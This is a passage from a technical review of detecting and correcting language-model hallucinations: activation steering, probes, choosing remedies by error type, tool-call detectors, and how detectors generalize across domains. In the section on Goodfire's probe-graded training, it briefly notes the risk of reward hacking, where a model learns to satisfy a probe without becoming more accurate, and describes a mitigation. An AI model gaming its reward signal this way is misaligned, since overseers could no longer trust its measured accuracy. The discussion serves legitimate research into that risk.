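
Here h is the current activation, m_correct is the average activation over correct answers, m_hallucinated is the average over hallucinated ones, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose an activation had two entries, with averages of (0.9, 0.5) for correct answers and (0.7, 0.6) for hallucinated ones. With α = 5, steering would add (1.0, −0.5), which is five times the difference between the averages, so the activation could easily end up far beyond the region where correct answers lie.

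Simhi and colleagues used this formula to check their knowledge labels. They applied it to 48 attention heads, parallel units within the attention step, choosing those whose activations best separated correct from hallucinated answers. They steered errors despite knowledge and missing-knowledge errors in separate experiments. These are the ranges over four kinds of prompt, with the last column taken from the experiments on errors despite knowledge:

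| Dataset and model | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Missing-knowledge errors corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B | 18–21% | 5–7% | 97–99% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 13–17% | 5–7% | 95–98% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 14–19% | 6–7% | 97–98% |
| Natural Questions, Gemma-2-9B | 7–13% | 4–7% | 94–97% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 11–19% | 2–5% | 93–96% |
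| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 13–23% | 4–6% | 96–99% |

In most settings, steering corrects errors made despite knowledge two to three times as often as errors from missing knowledge, which supports the distinction between the two types. But it is a weak remedy, since about four in five errors made despite knowledge remain even in the better cases. It also corrects a few missing-knowledge errors, probably because the model made a lucky guess or knew a fact that the six-answer test missed.

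Steering also had advantages in this experiment that it would not have in a deployed system. Simhi and colleagues knew the type of every error in advance and computed a separate steering vector for each type. A router would have to predict the type first, and the result doesn't show what happens if it predicts the wrong type and applies the other vector.

Steering can lose more right answers than it recovers, even if it spoils only a small percentage of them, because right answers are so much more common than errors. Llama-3.1-8B made roughly 825 errors on the 15,829 TriviaQA questions it had the knowledge to answer. Steering corrected 15.8% of such errors, or about 130, but it also spoiled 3% of right answers. Steering on every question would therefore lose about 455 right answers, more than three for each one recovered.

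A detector could restrict steering to the answers it flags. Suppose it caught 65% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the right answers, the rates of the long-answer probe described earlier. Steering would then recover about 84 answers and spoil about 45, for a net gain of roughly 40 in nearly 16,000 questions. The actual gain may be smaller, because the right answers that a detector flags are probably easier to spoil than average.

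A simpler remedy is to return to the plain prompt from the six-answer test, with greedy decoding. The model passed that test on all these questions, so this would by definition correct every one of these errors. The comparison is circular because the prompt helped to select the questions, and only a test on fresh questions could show how well the remedy works in general. But anyone who proposes steering for these errors should first check whether a plainer prompt does better.

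### Steering after a warning

FactCheckmate, by Alnuhait and colleagues, does use the early-warning probe described above to decide when to steer. If the probe estimates the chance of a factual answer at 0.3 or less, a second small network computes a vector and adds it to the activation at the question's last token. The system does this only once, before the model writes the first word of the answer.

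This vector depends on the question, unlike the fixed difference in the formula above. Alnuhait and colleagues trained the second network to move the activation after a wrong answer towards the activation the model has after reading the question with the right answer. Another version draws up to 30 random variations of the vector and uses the probe to pick the most promising one. This resembles resampling but takes much less computation because the model writes only one answer.

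GPT-4o compared the steered and unsteered answers to Natural Questions. The main version of steering won at least 60% of the comparisons for every model, and across all versions the win rate was 34.4% higher with steering than without. The abstract describes the steered outputs as "34.4% more factual", which is easy to misread as a gain in accuracy. Alnuhait and colleagues chose not to score steering by exact match because it gives no credit for partial improvements. They give the example of a model that changes its answer from "2025" to "May" when the right answer is "May 2024", though the user would still not have the right answer.

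The judge was also instructed to favour an answer that expressed uncertainty if the other one was wrong. When asked who played Angela's father in the television series *Boy Meets World*, the unsteered model named the wrong actor. The steered model answered "(Unknown)" and won. Abstaining is an improvement on a wrong answer, but it doesn't recover knowledge. The published win rates don't separate abstentions from correct answers, so they can't show how often steering produced the right answer.

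The system adds only about 1.2% to the running time, and one check suggests that it does little harm. On medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it steered 9 of 185 right answers and made 2 of them worse. However, it missed 505 of 1,177 errors. When Alnuhait and colleagues used the probe to choose among sampled answers without steering, it helped some models and hurt others.

### One vector or several

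If different errors need steering in different directions, a single steering vector may be too crude. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common falsehoods. Its 38 categories, such as conspiracies and logical falsehoods, describe a question's subject or the kind of trap it sets, but don't indicate whether the model has the right answer.

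For each question, the researchers subtracted the average activation over false answers from the average over true ones. They grouped the resulting directions by similarity and trained separate probes for each group, using the probes' weights as steering vectors. At run time, the method adds the vectors from all the groups:

h′ = h + Σ_c α(1 − p_c + β) v_c

v_c is the vector for group c, p_c is its probe's estimate of how truthful the current activation looks, and α and β are constants. With β at 0, a group whose probe gives 0.9 adds its vector at a tenth of full strength, and one whose probe gives 0.2 adds it at four fifths. The system doesn't have to assign the question to a category, so a weak classifier of error types can't make it choose the wrong correction.

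Using several vectors helped far more than varying the strength of one. On LLaMA-7B, a score that combines truth with informativeness rose from 23.1 to 27.6 with a single vector, to 29.7 with a single vector of variable strength, and to 40.4 with several vectors of fixed strength. Combining several vectors with variable strength raised it to 42.3. It isn't clear that grouping questions by kind of falsehood caused the improvement, since several vectors also offer more ways to change the output. Sorting the questions into random groups would be a useful control.

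The gains are smaller by other measures. Human raters judged 23% of LLaMA-7B's answers true without steering and 48% with it, compared with 24% and 58% for the automatic judge. With vectors and settings from TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points on both Natural Questions and MMLU. Steering also tended to make larger models decline to comment, which adding worked examples to the prompt reduced but did not eliminate. With those examples, steering raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's share of true answers from 58% to 72%, but most of the additional true answers gave little information, so the combined score rose only from 48.8 to 50.4.

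### Does a direction that predicts truth also control it?

Wang and colleagues' comparison of single directions gives weak evidence that steering along a probe's direction can help a model give the right answer. LLaMA-7B scored 23.1 without steering, 23.7 with random steering and 27.6 with the probe's weights as the direction, so the gain isn't just a result of disturbing the model. Steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers scored higher still, at 29.9, even though the probe's direction was the one trained to tell the two groups apart.

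In preliminary tests by Simhi and colleagues, accurate hallucination detection at a layer did not make it a safe place to intervene. They ranked layers by how well a linear classifier could detect hallucinations there, then steered the top five. In the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, steering at these layers corrected no errors and turned every right answer wrong. They tried only two steering strengths, α = 5 and α = 10, which may have been too strong.

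Intervening on the feedforward networks with α = 5 corrected 32% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, compared with 13% for the attention heads in the same test. But it preserved only 85% of the answers that were already right, compared with 98% for the heads. Simhi and colleagues chose the heads because intervening on them did the least damage.

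## Does choosing the remedy by error type beat one rule for every warning?

A system that predicts the kind of error can search only when the model lacks a fact, and use remedies that need fewer resources when the model knows it. This should give it an advantage over a system that responds to every warning the same way. The size of that advantage depends on how often the prediction is right and how serious the consequences of a wrong choice are.

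### The case for matching

Large commercial models also make errors despite having the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a short biography fits two scientists until one added fact rules out one of them. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 such questions, with error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% in the "names-only" setting. The models made many errors even when they answered separate questions about the same facts correctly, so a search for those facts would mostly return what the model can already state.

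*Attention Deficits in Language Models* similarly argues that errors in which a model picks the wrong value from several candidates in its prompt need different interventions from missing facts. One intervention it tests, checkpointing, makes the right value more available to the model. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0% to 99.8% on one version of the task and to 76.3% on another.

The same distinction applies to retrieved documents. If the fact linking two steps of a question is missing, the system needs a better search query, but if that fact is already in the prompt, the model needs to use it better. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* gives this as a reason better retrieval did not stop models from ignoring evidence.

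The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) concludes that no single approach can address every kind of failure and recommends combining several. This only weakly supports choosing the remedy by error type, because a system can combine remedies without predicting the type. For example, it could search after every warning and abstain if the new answer still looks risky.

### The case for one score

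A single score is enough if every kind of error calls for the same response. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 simulated environments in which a model can either answer directly or call a tool. The model may need the tool because the numbers are too large, because it lacks a fact, or because the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. One linear probe covers all three cases. It reads the activations at the end of the input and predicts whether the model would fail without the tool. The system then begins the model's reply with a sentence that commits it to using the tool or to answering directly.

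Across the models tested, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Among alternatives based on prompting or written reasoning, the best one with similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%. The probe doesn't need to distinguish between causes of failure, because the remedy is the same for all of them. Its AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 is partly due to the task design, because some hard questions are about invented people and events while some easy ones are about facts such as the capital of France. On tasks of medium difficulty, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91.

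*ReLope* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images. If a score based on a small model's activations is too low, the system passes the question to a larger model.

A single score is also easy to adjust. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), the designer sets the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, a Llama model answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy when the penalty was half the reward. When the penalty was four times the reward, it answered 16% of questions, all correctly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a system that receives the required level of confidence along with each question.

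Predicting the type of error requires more training data. At the rates in Simhi and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, 10,000 questions would produce about 3,500 errors, all of which could be used to train a probe for errors in general. Only about 350 of them would be errors despite knowledge.

### When the type changes the decision

Suppose a probe reads the activations h and gives a probability to each error type t. The system should choose the remedy a with the highest value of

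Σ_t P(t | h) · U(a, t) − cost(a)

where U(a, t) is the average value of the outcome when remedy a meets an error of type t. This is the standard approach of cost-sensitive learning, for which *UtilityBench* (2026) cites a 2001 paper by Elkan.

Predicting the type of error can improve the choice of remedy only if different types have different best remedies. If one remedy has the highest net benefit for every type, it also has the highest expected net benefit, however likely each type is.

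In an illustrative example, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Resampling subtracts 0.05 from the score and corrects 60% of the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, but only 4% of those it makes because it lacks the knowledge. Retrieval subtracts 0.30 and corrects 70% of each kind.

| Remedy | Error despite knowledge | Missing-knowledge error |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
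| Resample | 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.04 − 0.96 − 0.05 = −0.97 |
| Retrieve | 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

The best remedy does differ between the types. If q is the probability that the model has the fact, resampling is worth

0.15q − 0.97(1 − q) = 1.12q − 0.97

Resampling beats retrieval, which has a value of 0.10, only if q is above about 0.955. If retrieval is unavailable, resampling beats abstaining only if q is above about 0.866. The thresholds are so high because resampling when the model lacks the fact loses 1.07, while retrieving when resampling would have been better loses only 0.05.

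Few probes could give that much certainty about the type. Suppose 63% of the errors are errors despite knowledge, roughly the share on Kim and colleagues' rewording test, and the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.89, about the best figure for any of Orgad and colleagues' error types, the router would choose resampling for 28% of the errors despite knowledge and 1% of the others. The average value per error would rise from 0.100 with retrieval alone to about 0.105. Perfect knowledge of the type would raise it only to 0.132. With an AUROC of 0.64, typical of their harder types, the router would almost never choose resampling. If only a tenth of the errors were errors despite knowledge, as on the six-answer test, the router would choose resampling for less than 2% of the errors despite knowledge, even with the better probe.

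The best remedy depends on the numbers used. If resampling corrected 90% of errors despite knowledge, the threshold for preferring it to retrieval would fall from 0.955 to 0.62, and a moderately good probe could be useful. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, abstaining would be best for both error types, and the router would be unnecessary.

The example also assumes that every warning is correct. A real router would need to include "no error" as a type and keeping the answer as a remedy. It would also need reliable probabilities. When a probability is known only within a range, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* recommends the action with the best worst case. If q could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.98, the recommended action would be retrieval, because resampling is worth −0.07 when q is 0.80.

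### Fourteen methods, tested by error type

Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring how well remedies work on different types of error. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the two models and the questions they had labelled. Each method received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

The table shows average results for the methods that use some measure of uncertainty. Rewordable errors, which the paper calls semantic illusions, can be fixed by at least one of the tested wordings or settings. Persistent errors, which it calls confabulations, can't be fixed by any of them.

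| | Rewordable errors | Persistent errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions ask only for the answer** | | | |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the detector | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Corrected, out of those detected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| **One instruction also invites "I don't know"** | | | |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
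| Missed by the detector | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, out of those detected | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucinations. A detector can therefore seem effective by flagging answers that already contain a warning. On average, the detectors missed half of the persistent errors, which the model asserts even when invited to decline. But miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so the averages are a poor guide to any one detector's performance.

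The difference in correction rates is much clearer. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the rewordable errors they detected and about 4% of the persistent ones, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. Only methods that bring in external knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%, and they corrected a larger share of the rewordable ones.

Among the uncertainty signals, those based on activations were best at detecting and correcting persistent errors. They also detected persistent errors better than rewordable ones. Agreement among samples led to the most corrections of rewordable errors, and uncertainty stated in words was best at detecting questions where the model expressed doubt. Only four of the methods use activations, and two of these also use another kind of signal, so the ranking could easily change with a different selection of methods.

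The 20% figure may understate what a search could do. The external-knowledge group has only three methods, and none is an ordinary web search. One passes on evidence from a larger model, and another edits facts into the model itself. None of the correction rates account for right answers that the methods flagged or made wrong.

### Two readings of these results

Supporters of matching the remedy to the error type see the correction rates as strong evidence, because the type predicted which remedies would work even though no method had access to it. The external-knowledge methods also flagged all types at similar rates, so they used outside knowledge on errors that rewording the prompt might have fixed. Kim and colleagues recommend trying other wordings first. Of the 91 papers they audited, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of these had not tested whether rewording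 the prompt would help.

This evidence is partly circular, because an error counts as persistent only if no wording, instruction or decoding setting fixes it. Remedies that work in a similar way are likely to fail on such errors too. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases, including some that act on the model's activations. That is a fair reply, but those methods don't add facts either, so they would probably do badly when facts are missing.

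In Kim and colleagues' study, external knowledge corrected more errors of both types than methods that act during generation or check the answer afterwards. This could support using one rule, because if one remedy is best for both types, predicting the type can save money but can't improve the answers. However, when Kim and colleagues grouped the methods differently, those that take account of prompt wording had the highest correction rate for rewordable errors, so the study doesn't settle which remedy is best for those errors.

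The low success rates are a bigger problem for matching remedies to error types. Suppose a right answer gains one point and abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, a remedy has to succeed more than half the time to beat abstaining. A remedy that succeeds 30% of the time beats abstaining only if a wrong answer loses less than 0.43 points, even ignoring the resources the remedy uses. At a 20% success rate, the limit is 0.25 points. By these averages, a cautious system should abstain for both types of error. Better remedies might change this, as might a second check that withholds the new answer if it still looks wrong.

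The simplest intervention in the study, inviting the model to answer "I don't know", uses no detector and cut the share of persistent errors from 0.36 to 0.04. Supporters of one rule can reasonably argue for trying this before building a router that chooses a remedy by error type. However, when a question is no longer labeled a persistent error, that doesn't mean the model would usually decline to answer it.

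*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested the effect of telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The 50 test items included answerable questions, questions with no answer in the supplied text and questions with conflicting sources. The instruction raised accuracy, which counts correct abstentions, from 70% to 98%. A separate gate blocked answers that scored too low on agreement across samples, stability under rephrasing and overlap with the source text. The gate alone reached 82%, and adding it to the instruction did not improve accuracy further. The gate missed seven of the ten items with conflicting sources because the model confidently chose one side.

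The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refuse 10% of answerable questions, but the test had only ten such questions. The instruction was less reliable with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. In a second test, none of the 100 questions came with source text, so the model should have abstained every time, but it abstained on only 62. The gate blocked all 100, though a system that refused every question would have done equally well.

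### Two detectors, two remedies

No published trial appears to have predicted the type of a factual error from activations and then chosen among abstention, retrieval and resampling. The closest work is on tool use. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PRISMS, a system that predicts two opposite failures: calling a tool when none suits the request, and failing to call a tool that the request requires.

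Each failure has its own detector and its own steering direction. Each detector reads a small set of neurons at the end of the prompt. If the first detector predicts an unnecessary call, the system steers the model away from calling. Otherwise, if the second predicts a missing call, the system steers the model towards one. If neither detector gives a warning, the model runs unchanged.

Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, PRISMS reduced unnecessary tool calls from 13.1% to 2.6% of cases and raised correct calls on requests that required a tool from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering Qwen3-14B away from calls on every prompt cut its calls to nonexistent tools from 42.0% to 2.3%, but also cut its correct calls from 76.7% to 58.1%. The type of error matters here because the remedy for one failure makes the other more likely.

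Ke and colleagues also ran two useful controls. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls when required |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| PRISMS | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Detector decisions shuffled among prompts | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Real detector decisions, random steering directions | 5.6% | 80.0% |

Choosing the right prompts mattered, because shuffling the decisions removed nearly all the benefit. The direction mattered little for unnecessary calls. A random direction achieved 21.5 of the 23.7 points of improvement, so almost any disturbance at the right moment prevented most of these calls on this model. For required calls, a random direction achieved only 4.4 of the 15.5 points.

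These controls don't compare PRISMS with a single score and a single remedy. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for nearly every model and type of failure, but their task was easier than it would be in ordinary use. Ke and colleagues, much like Liang and colleagues, kept only prompts on which the model failed in all eight samples or in none.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* later tested PRISMS and four other methods on six versions of the same tools. On the version used for tuning, PRISMS reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of tool-selection errors from 22.8% to 15.8%. On a version that replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name, PRISMS raised it from 50.4% to 53.3%. Averaged over all six versions, the error rate was 41.7% with PRISMS and 41.4% without it. The other four methods did slightly worse.

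This test counts wrong choices when a correct tool is always available, so it can't show whether PRISMS still prevents calls when no tool is suitable, which was one of its two main aims. But it shows that a remedy can depend on details of the tuning data unrelated to the type of error.

The same paper proposes a remedy that uses the current tool list instead of a fixed direction. When a probe detects a conflict between the model's habits and the available tools, the system strengthens the model's attention to the tools' names and descriptions. While the model is writing arguments for a tool, the system strengthens attention to that tool's specification instead. The choice depends on the stage of the task, which is already available to the system. The remedy reduced the average error rate across the six versions by 23.7 points.

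### Letting the model choose between correcting and retracting

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that trains the model to choose the remedy itself and uses probes to grade the result.

The researchers studied long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds checkable claims in the text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe gives a warning, the model has to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then write a suitable response. A good retraction identifies the error and admits uncertainty. A good correction also has to replace the error with a true statement, so the researchers trained one probe to grade retractions and another to grade corrections.

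For a correction, the reward during training is

reward = legibility × relevance × score from the correction probe

The retraction probe replaces the correction probe when the model retracts. The frozen original model evaluates legibility and relevance. Training pushes the model towards three corrections for every two retractions, so that it doesn't just choose the easier option. At test time, the model writes 32 responses to each warning. The system picks the most common action, then uses the response that the probe for that action rates highest.

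The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 35 points came from inserting the responses into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the model more careful afterwards. Another 13 points came from correcting or retracting errors, and 10 came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The untrained model, using the same detectors and inserting its own responses, reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so training helped, but much of the benefit came from the warnings.

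For every 100 hallucinations, the results were roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| The detector missed it | 44 |
| Detected and corrected | 12 |
| Detected and retracted | 20 |
| Detected but handled badly | 24 |

Goodfire's researchers say that the model learned to correct what it knew and retract what it didn't. If so, it matched the remedy to the type of error without an explicit type predictor. But they didn't check whether the model had the relevant facts, or compare their system with one that always retracts. Successful retractions outnumbered successful corrections, even though training favoured corrections. If a false correction is much worse than a retraction, a system that always retracts might do better.

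Computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for grading by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When the researchers used the probes and the model itself to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

Training against a probe could teach a model to satisfy the probe without becoming more accurate. To reduce this risk, the researchers computed the probe's scores from the frozen original model, whose activations the trained model can't directly alter. After training, the model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not just learned to say less. Gemini supplied the probes' labels and also graded the outcomes, so any systematic mistakes in its judgement could affect both.

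### The trial that is missing

To test whether matching remedies to error types helps, a trial should use the same questions and the same set of remedies throughout and change only the rule for choosing a remedy. Existing routers don't provide this comparison for factual errors. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), for example, describes a system that considers a question from several angles and decides whether the model's knowledge is conflicting, insufficient or consistent. The system gives a combined answer when the knowledge is consistent and abstains in the other two cases, in a different way for each, so two of its three types get nearly the same remedy.

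The researchers would first run every remedy on every question and record the result, including the questions the model originally answered correctly. They could then compare these rules without having to generate new answers for each one:

- Always retrieve, or always invite the model to say "I don't know", with no detector.
- Use one risk score and one fallback, with a separate version for each remedy.
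- Use one risk score with several thresholds, so that moderate risk leads to resampling and high risk to retrieval or abstention.
- Predict the type from activations and choose the remedy by the rule above.
- Predict the type from a few sampled answers, without activations.
- Keep the router's choices but shuffle them among the flagged questions.
- Choose the remedy using the true type, as measured by repeated testing.

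The rule that uses the true error type should be tested first, because it needs no probe and shows how much perfect type prediction could gain. If it barely beats the best single fallback, better type prediction isn't worth pursuing. It might still be worth predicting directly whether each remedy would succeed, as HARISSA's probes do for different ways of answering. The decision rule needs only the expected result of each remedy, and the error type is just one way to estimate that.

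A detector that decides when to retrieve documents can avoid the harm of always retrieving without improving on never retrieving. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) reports that retrieving documents for every question increased a model's failures on a mental health safety test. A selective system retrieved for only 7.5% of the questions and avoided the increase, but it failed as often as the model with no retrieval.

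Every rule should have the same budget for computation and searches, and the results should include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Counting only wrong answers would favour a system that answers fewer questions, even if its answers are less reliable. For example, a system that answers 80% of questions and gets 25% of those wrong makes 20 errors per 100 questions, while one that answers 50% and gets 30% of those wrong makes 15.

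Detector scores can't replace these measures. In *ReLope*, replacing images with written captions made the model's errors easier for a probe to detect, raising its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85, but cut the model's accuracy from 79% to 69%.

The trial would also have to be larger than most studies of selective retrieval. Suppose two rules give different results on 10% of questions, with the better rule doing better on 6% and worse on 4%. Detecting that two-point difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 2,000 questions, four times as many as Baek and colleagues used per dataset. A one-point difference would take about 8,000.

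## Do detectors still work on questions unlike their training data?

Researchers usually train a probe on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. A law firm that adds a detector to its chatbot can't do this, because nobody has labelled the questions its lawyers will ask. The detector will be useful to the firm only if it has learned to recognise errors rather than some quirk of its training data, and if what it learned also holds for legal questions.

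### Scores inflated by the test data

To look for such quirks, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets. They also ran a few of the methods on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Four of the datasets supply both a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt, instead of having the model write its own. A detector can then score well just by picking up textual differences between them. For example, ChatGPT generated the answer pairs in HaluEval, and if it tended to make the false answers longer, a probe could succeed by measuring length.

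To find out how much the text gives away, the researchers built a baseline that never runs the language model. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more, and compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two lists. The similarity is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The table shows AUROC values for this baseline and two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the differences between activations at four layers.

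| Dataset | Answers in the prompt? | Text-only baseline | Azaria and Mitchell's design | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, the baseline scores slightly higher than DRIFT. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the researchers reran it with answers that the model wrote freely.

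That second run is stronger evidence than the baseline. The baseline uses the reference answer, which no detector has in ordinary use, and a wrong answer will usually differ from the reference. A high baseline score shows that text alone can separate the labels, but not that a particular probe separates them that way. Azaria and Mitchell's design scored only 0.54, so it apparently used no shortcut in these prompts.

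*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses nearly the same design on HaluEval and reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The dataset again supplied the answers, but the model read only one at a time, which may explain the difference in results. The training and test items came from the same sample of 400.

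Another of Aiersilan's results suggests that a simple feature may separate HaluEval's hallucinated answers from its correct ones. The spread of the last token's attention in the network's first block had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on its own. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But attention can also spread more widely over a longer text, so this measure may partly reflect length. The study has no text-only detector that could test this.

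Aiersilan acknowledges that the design favours probes. Sampling-based methods scored at most 0.541, but they measured how much the model's own answers vary, which has little to do with whether a supplied answer is true. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, similarly limit their claims to paired examples, on which a simple probe reached 0.952.

### What remains on freely written answers

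Hussain and Kantarcioglu class two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely written, but the results on them differ sharply. Supervised probes do well on HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. Azaria and Mitchell's probe design averaged 0.88 over the twelve models, compared with 0.56 for a method that checks ten sampled answers for contradictions.

Some of that success may still come from wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that their text-only baseline is at chance on freely written answers, but their results table gives it a score of 0.77 on HaluBench. If the table is right, the probes beat the baseline by about 0.14 rather than 0.41. The probes' scores on HaluBench also levelled off at about 20 labelled examples, which could mean that the error signal is strong or that the dataset contains an easy cue.

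RAGTruth consists of answers based on retrieved documents, and human experts marked the parts that the documents don't support. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. With 153 hallucinated answers and 347 faithful ones, guessing would usually score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so nearly all the methods are indistinguishable from chance. But in the results table, one method scored 0.39, and another, which measures how much the activations vary across ten samples, scored 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, the paper is wrong to describe RAGTruth as an unsolved problem.

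The failure on RAGTruth also has a narrower explanation. Llama-3.3-70B seems to have been reading other models' answers, because the experts labelled them before its release. The observer models in *Grounding Probes* (2026) and *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also read other models' answers. A probe that detects missing knowledge would also be little help in finding answers that contradict a document. Detectors that use activations can still work on document-based answers, as Huang and colleagues' system did at Capital One.

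### When the task needs a different skill

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences that require common sense. For each test dataset, they used the layer and token that worked best on it, which gives the transferred probes a small advantage.

The transfer score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, scores 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether two tasks share any information about errors, but in use such a probe would mostly flag right answers.

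Transferred probes rarely beat a simple alternative, the lowest raw score the model gave to any exact answer token. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.5, but their advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers subtracted the alternative's AUROC, which weakens the evidence for a general error signal. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills. Probes carried over among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all ask for remembered facts, and among three datasets that test common-sense reasoning. Transfer between trivia and arithmetic worked better in one direction than the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

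Yax and colleagues found that a model's predictions of its own accuracy track the consistency of its answers more closely as questions move further from the training data. On an unfamiliar task, a probe may therefore mostly measure how consistently the model gives the same answer. Output probabilities contain much of the same information and can be used without training a probe.

### Hallucination neurons across six domains

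Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even larger drop with a different kind of detector. It uses individual neurons, the units inside a model's feedforward networks. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, and called them H-neurons. To find them, researchers first measure how much each neuron j contributes to the output of its layer:

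c_j = a_j · ‖w_j‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation and ‖w_j‖ is the length of the weight vector that carries it onward. They then train a logistic regression on all these contributions with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The few neurons that keep a weight are the hallucination neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi trained such classifiers on six datasets and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every classifier on every dataset. These are the average AUROC values over the models:

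| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
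| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifiers scored an average of 0.783 on the training domain and 0.563 on the others. Guessing scores 0.5, so they lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. The paper describes the drop as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power, which understates it because that figure is measured from zero.

The six datasets probably don't all test hallucination. The finance task is to classify a sentence from the financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The moral task is to give a verdict on an action, and the code task is to determine whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Every answer that differs from the key counts as a hallucination. But calling a neutral sentence positive is a misreading of the text provided, which is different from inventing a fact. Errors on these three datasets would be better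 called classification errors.

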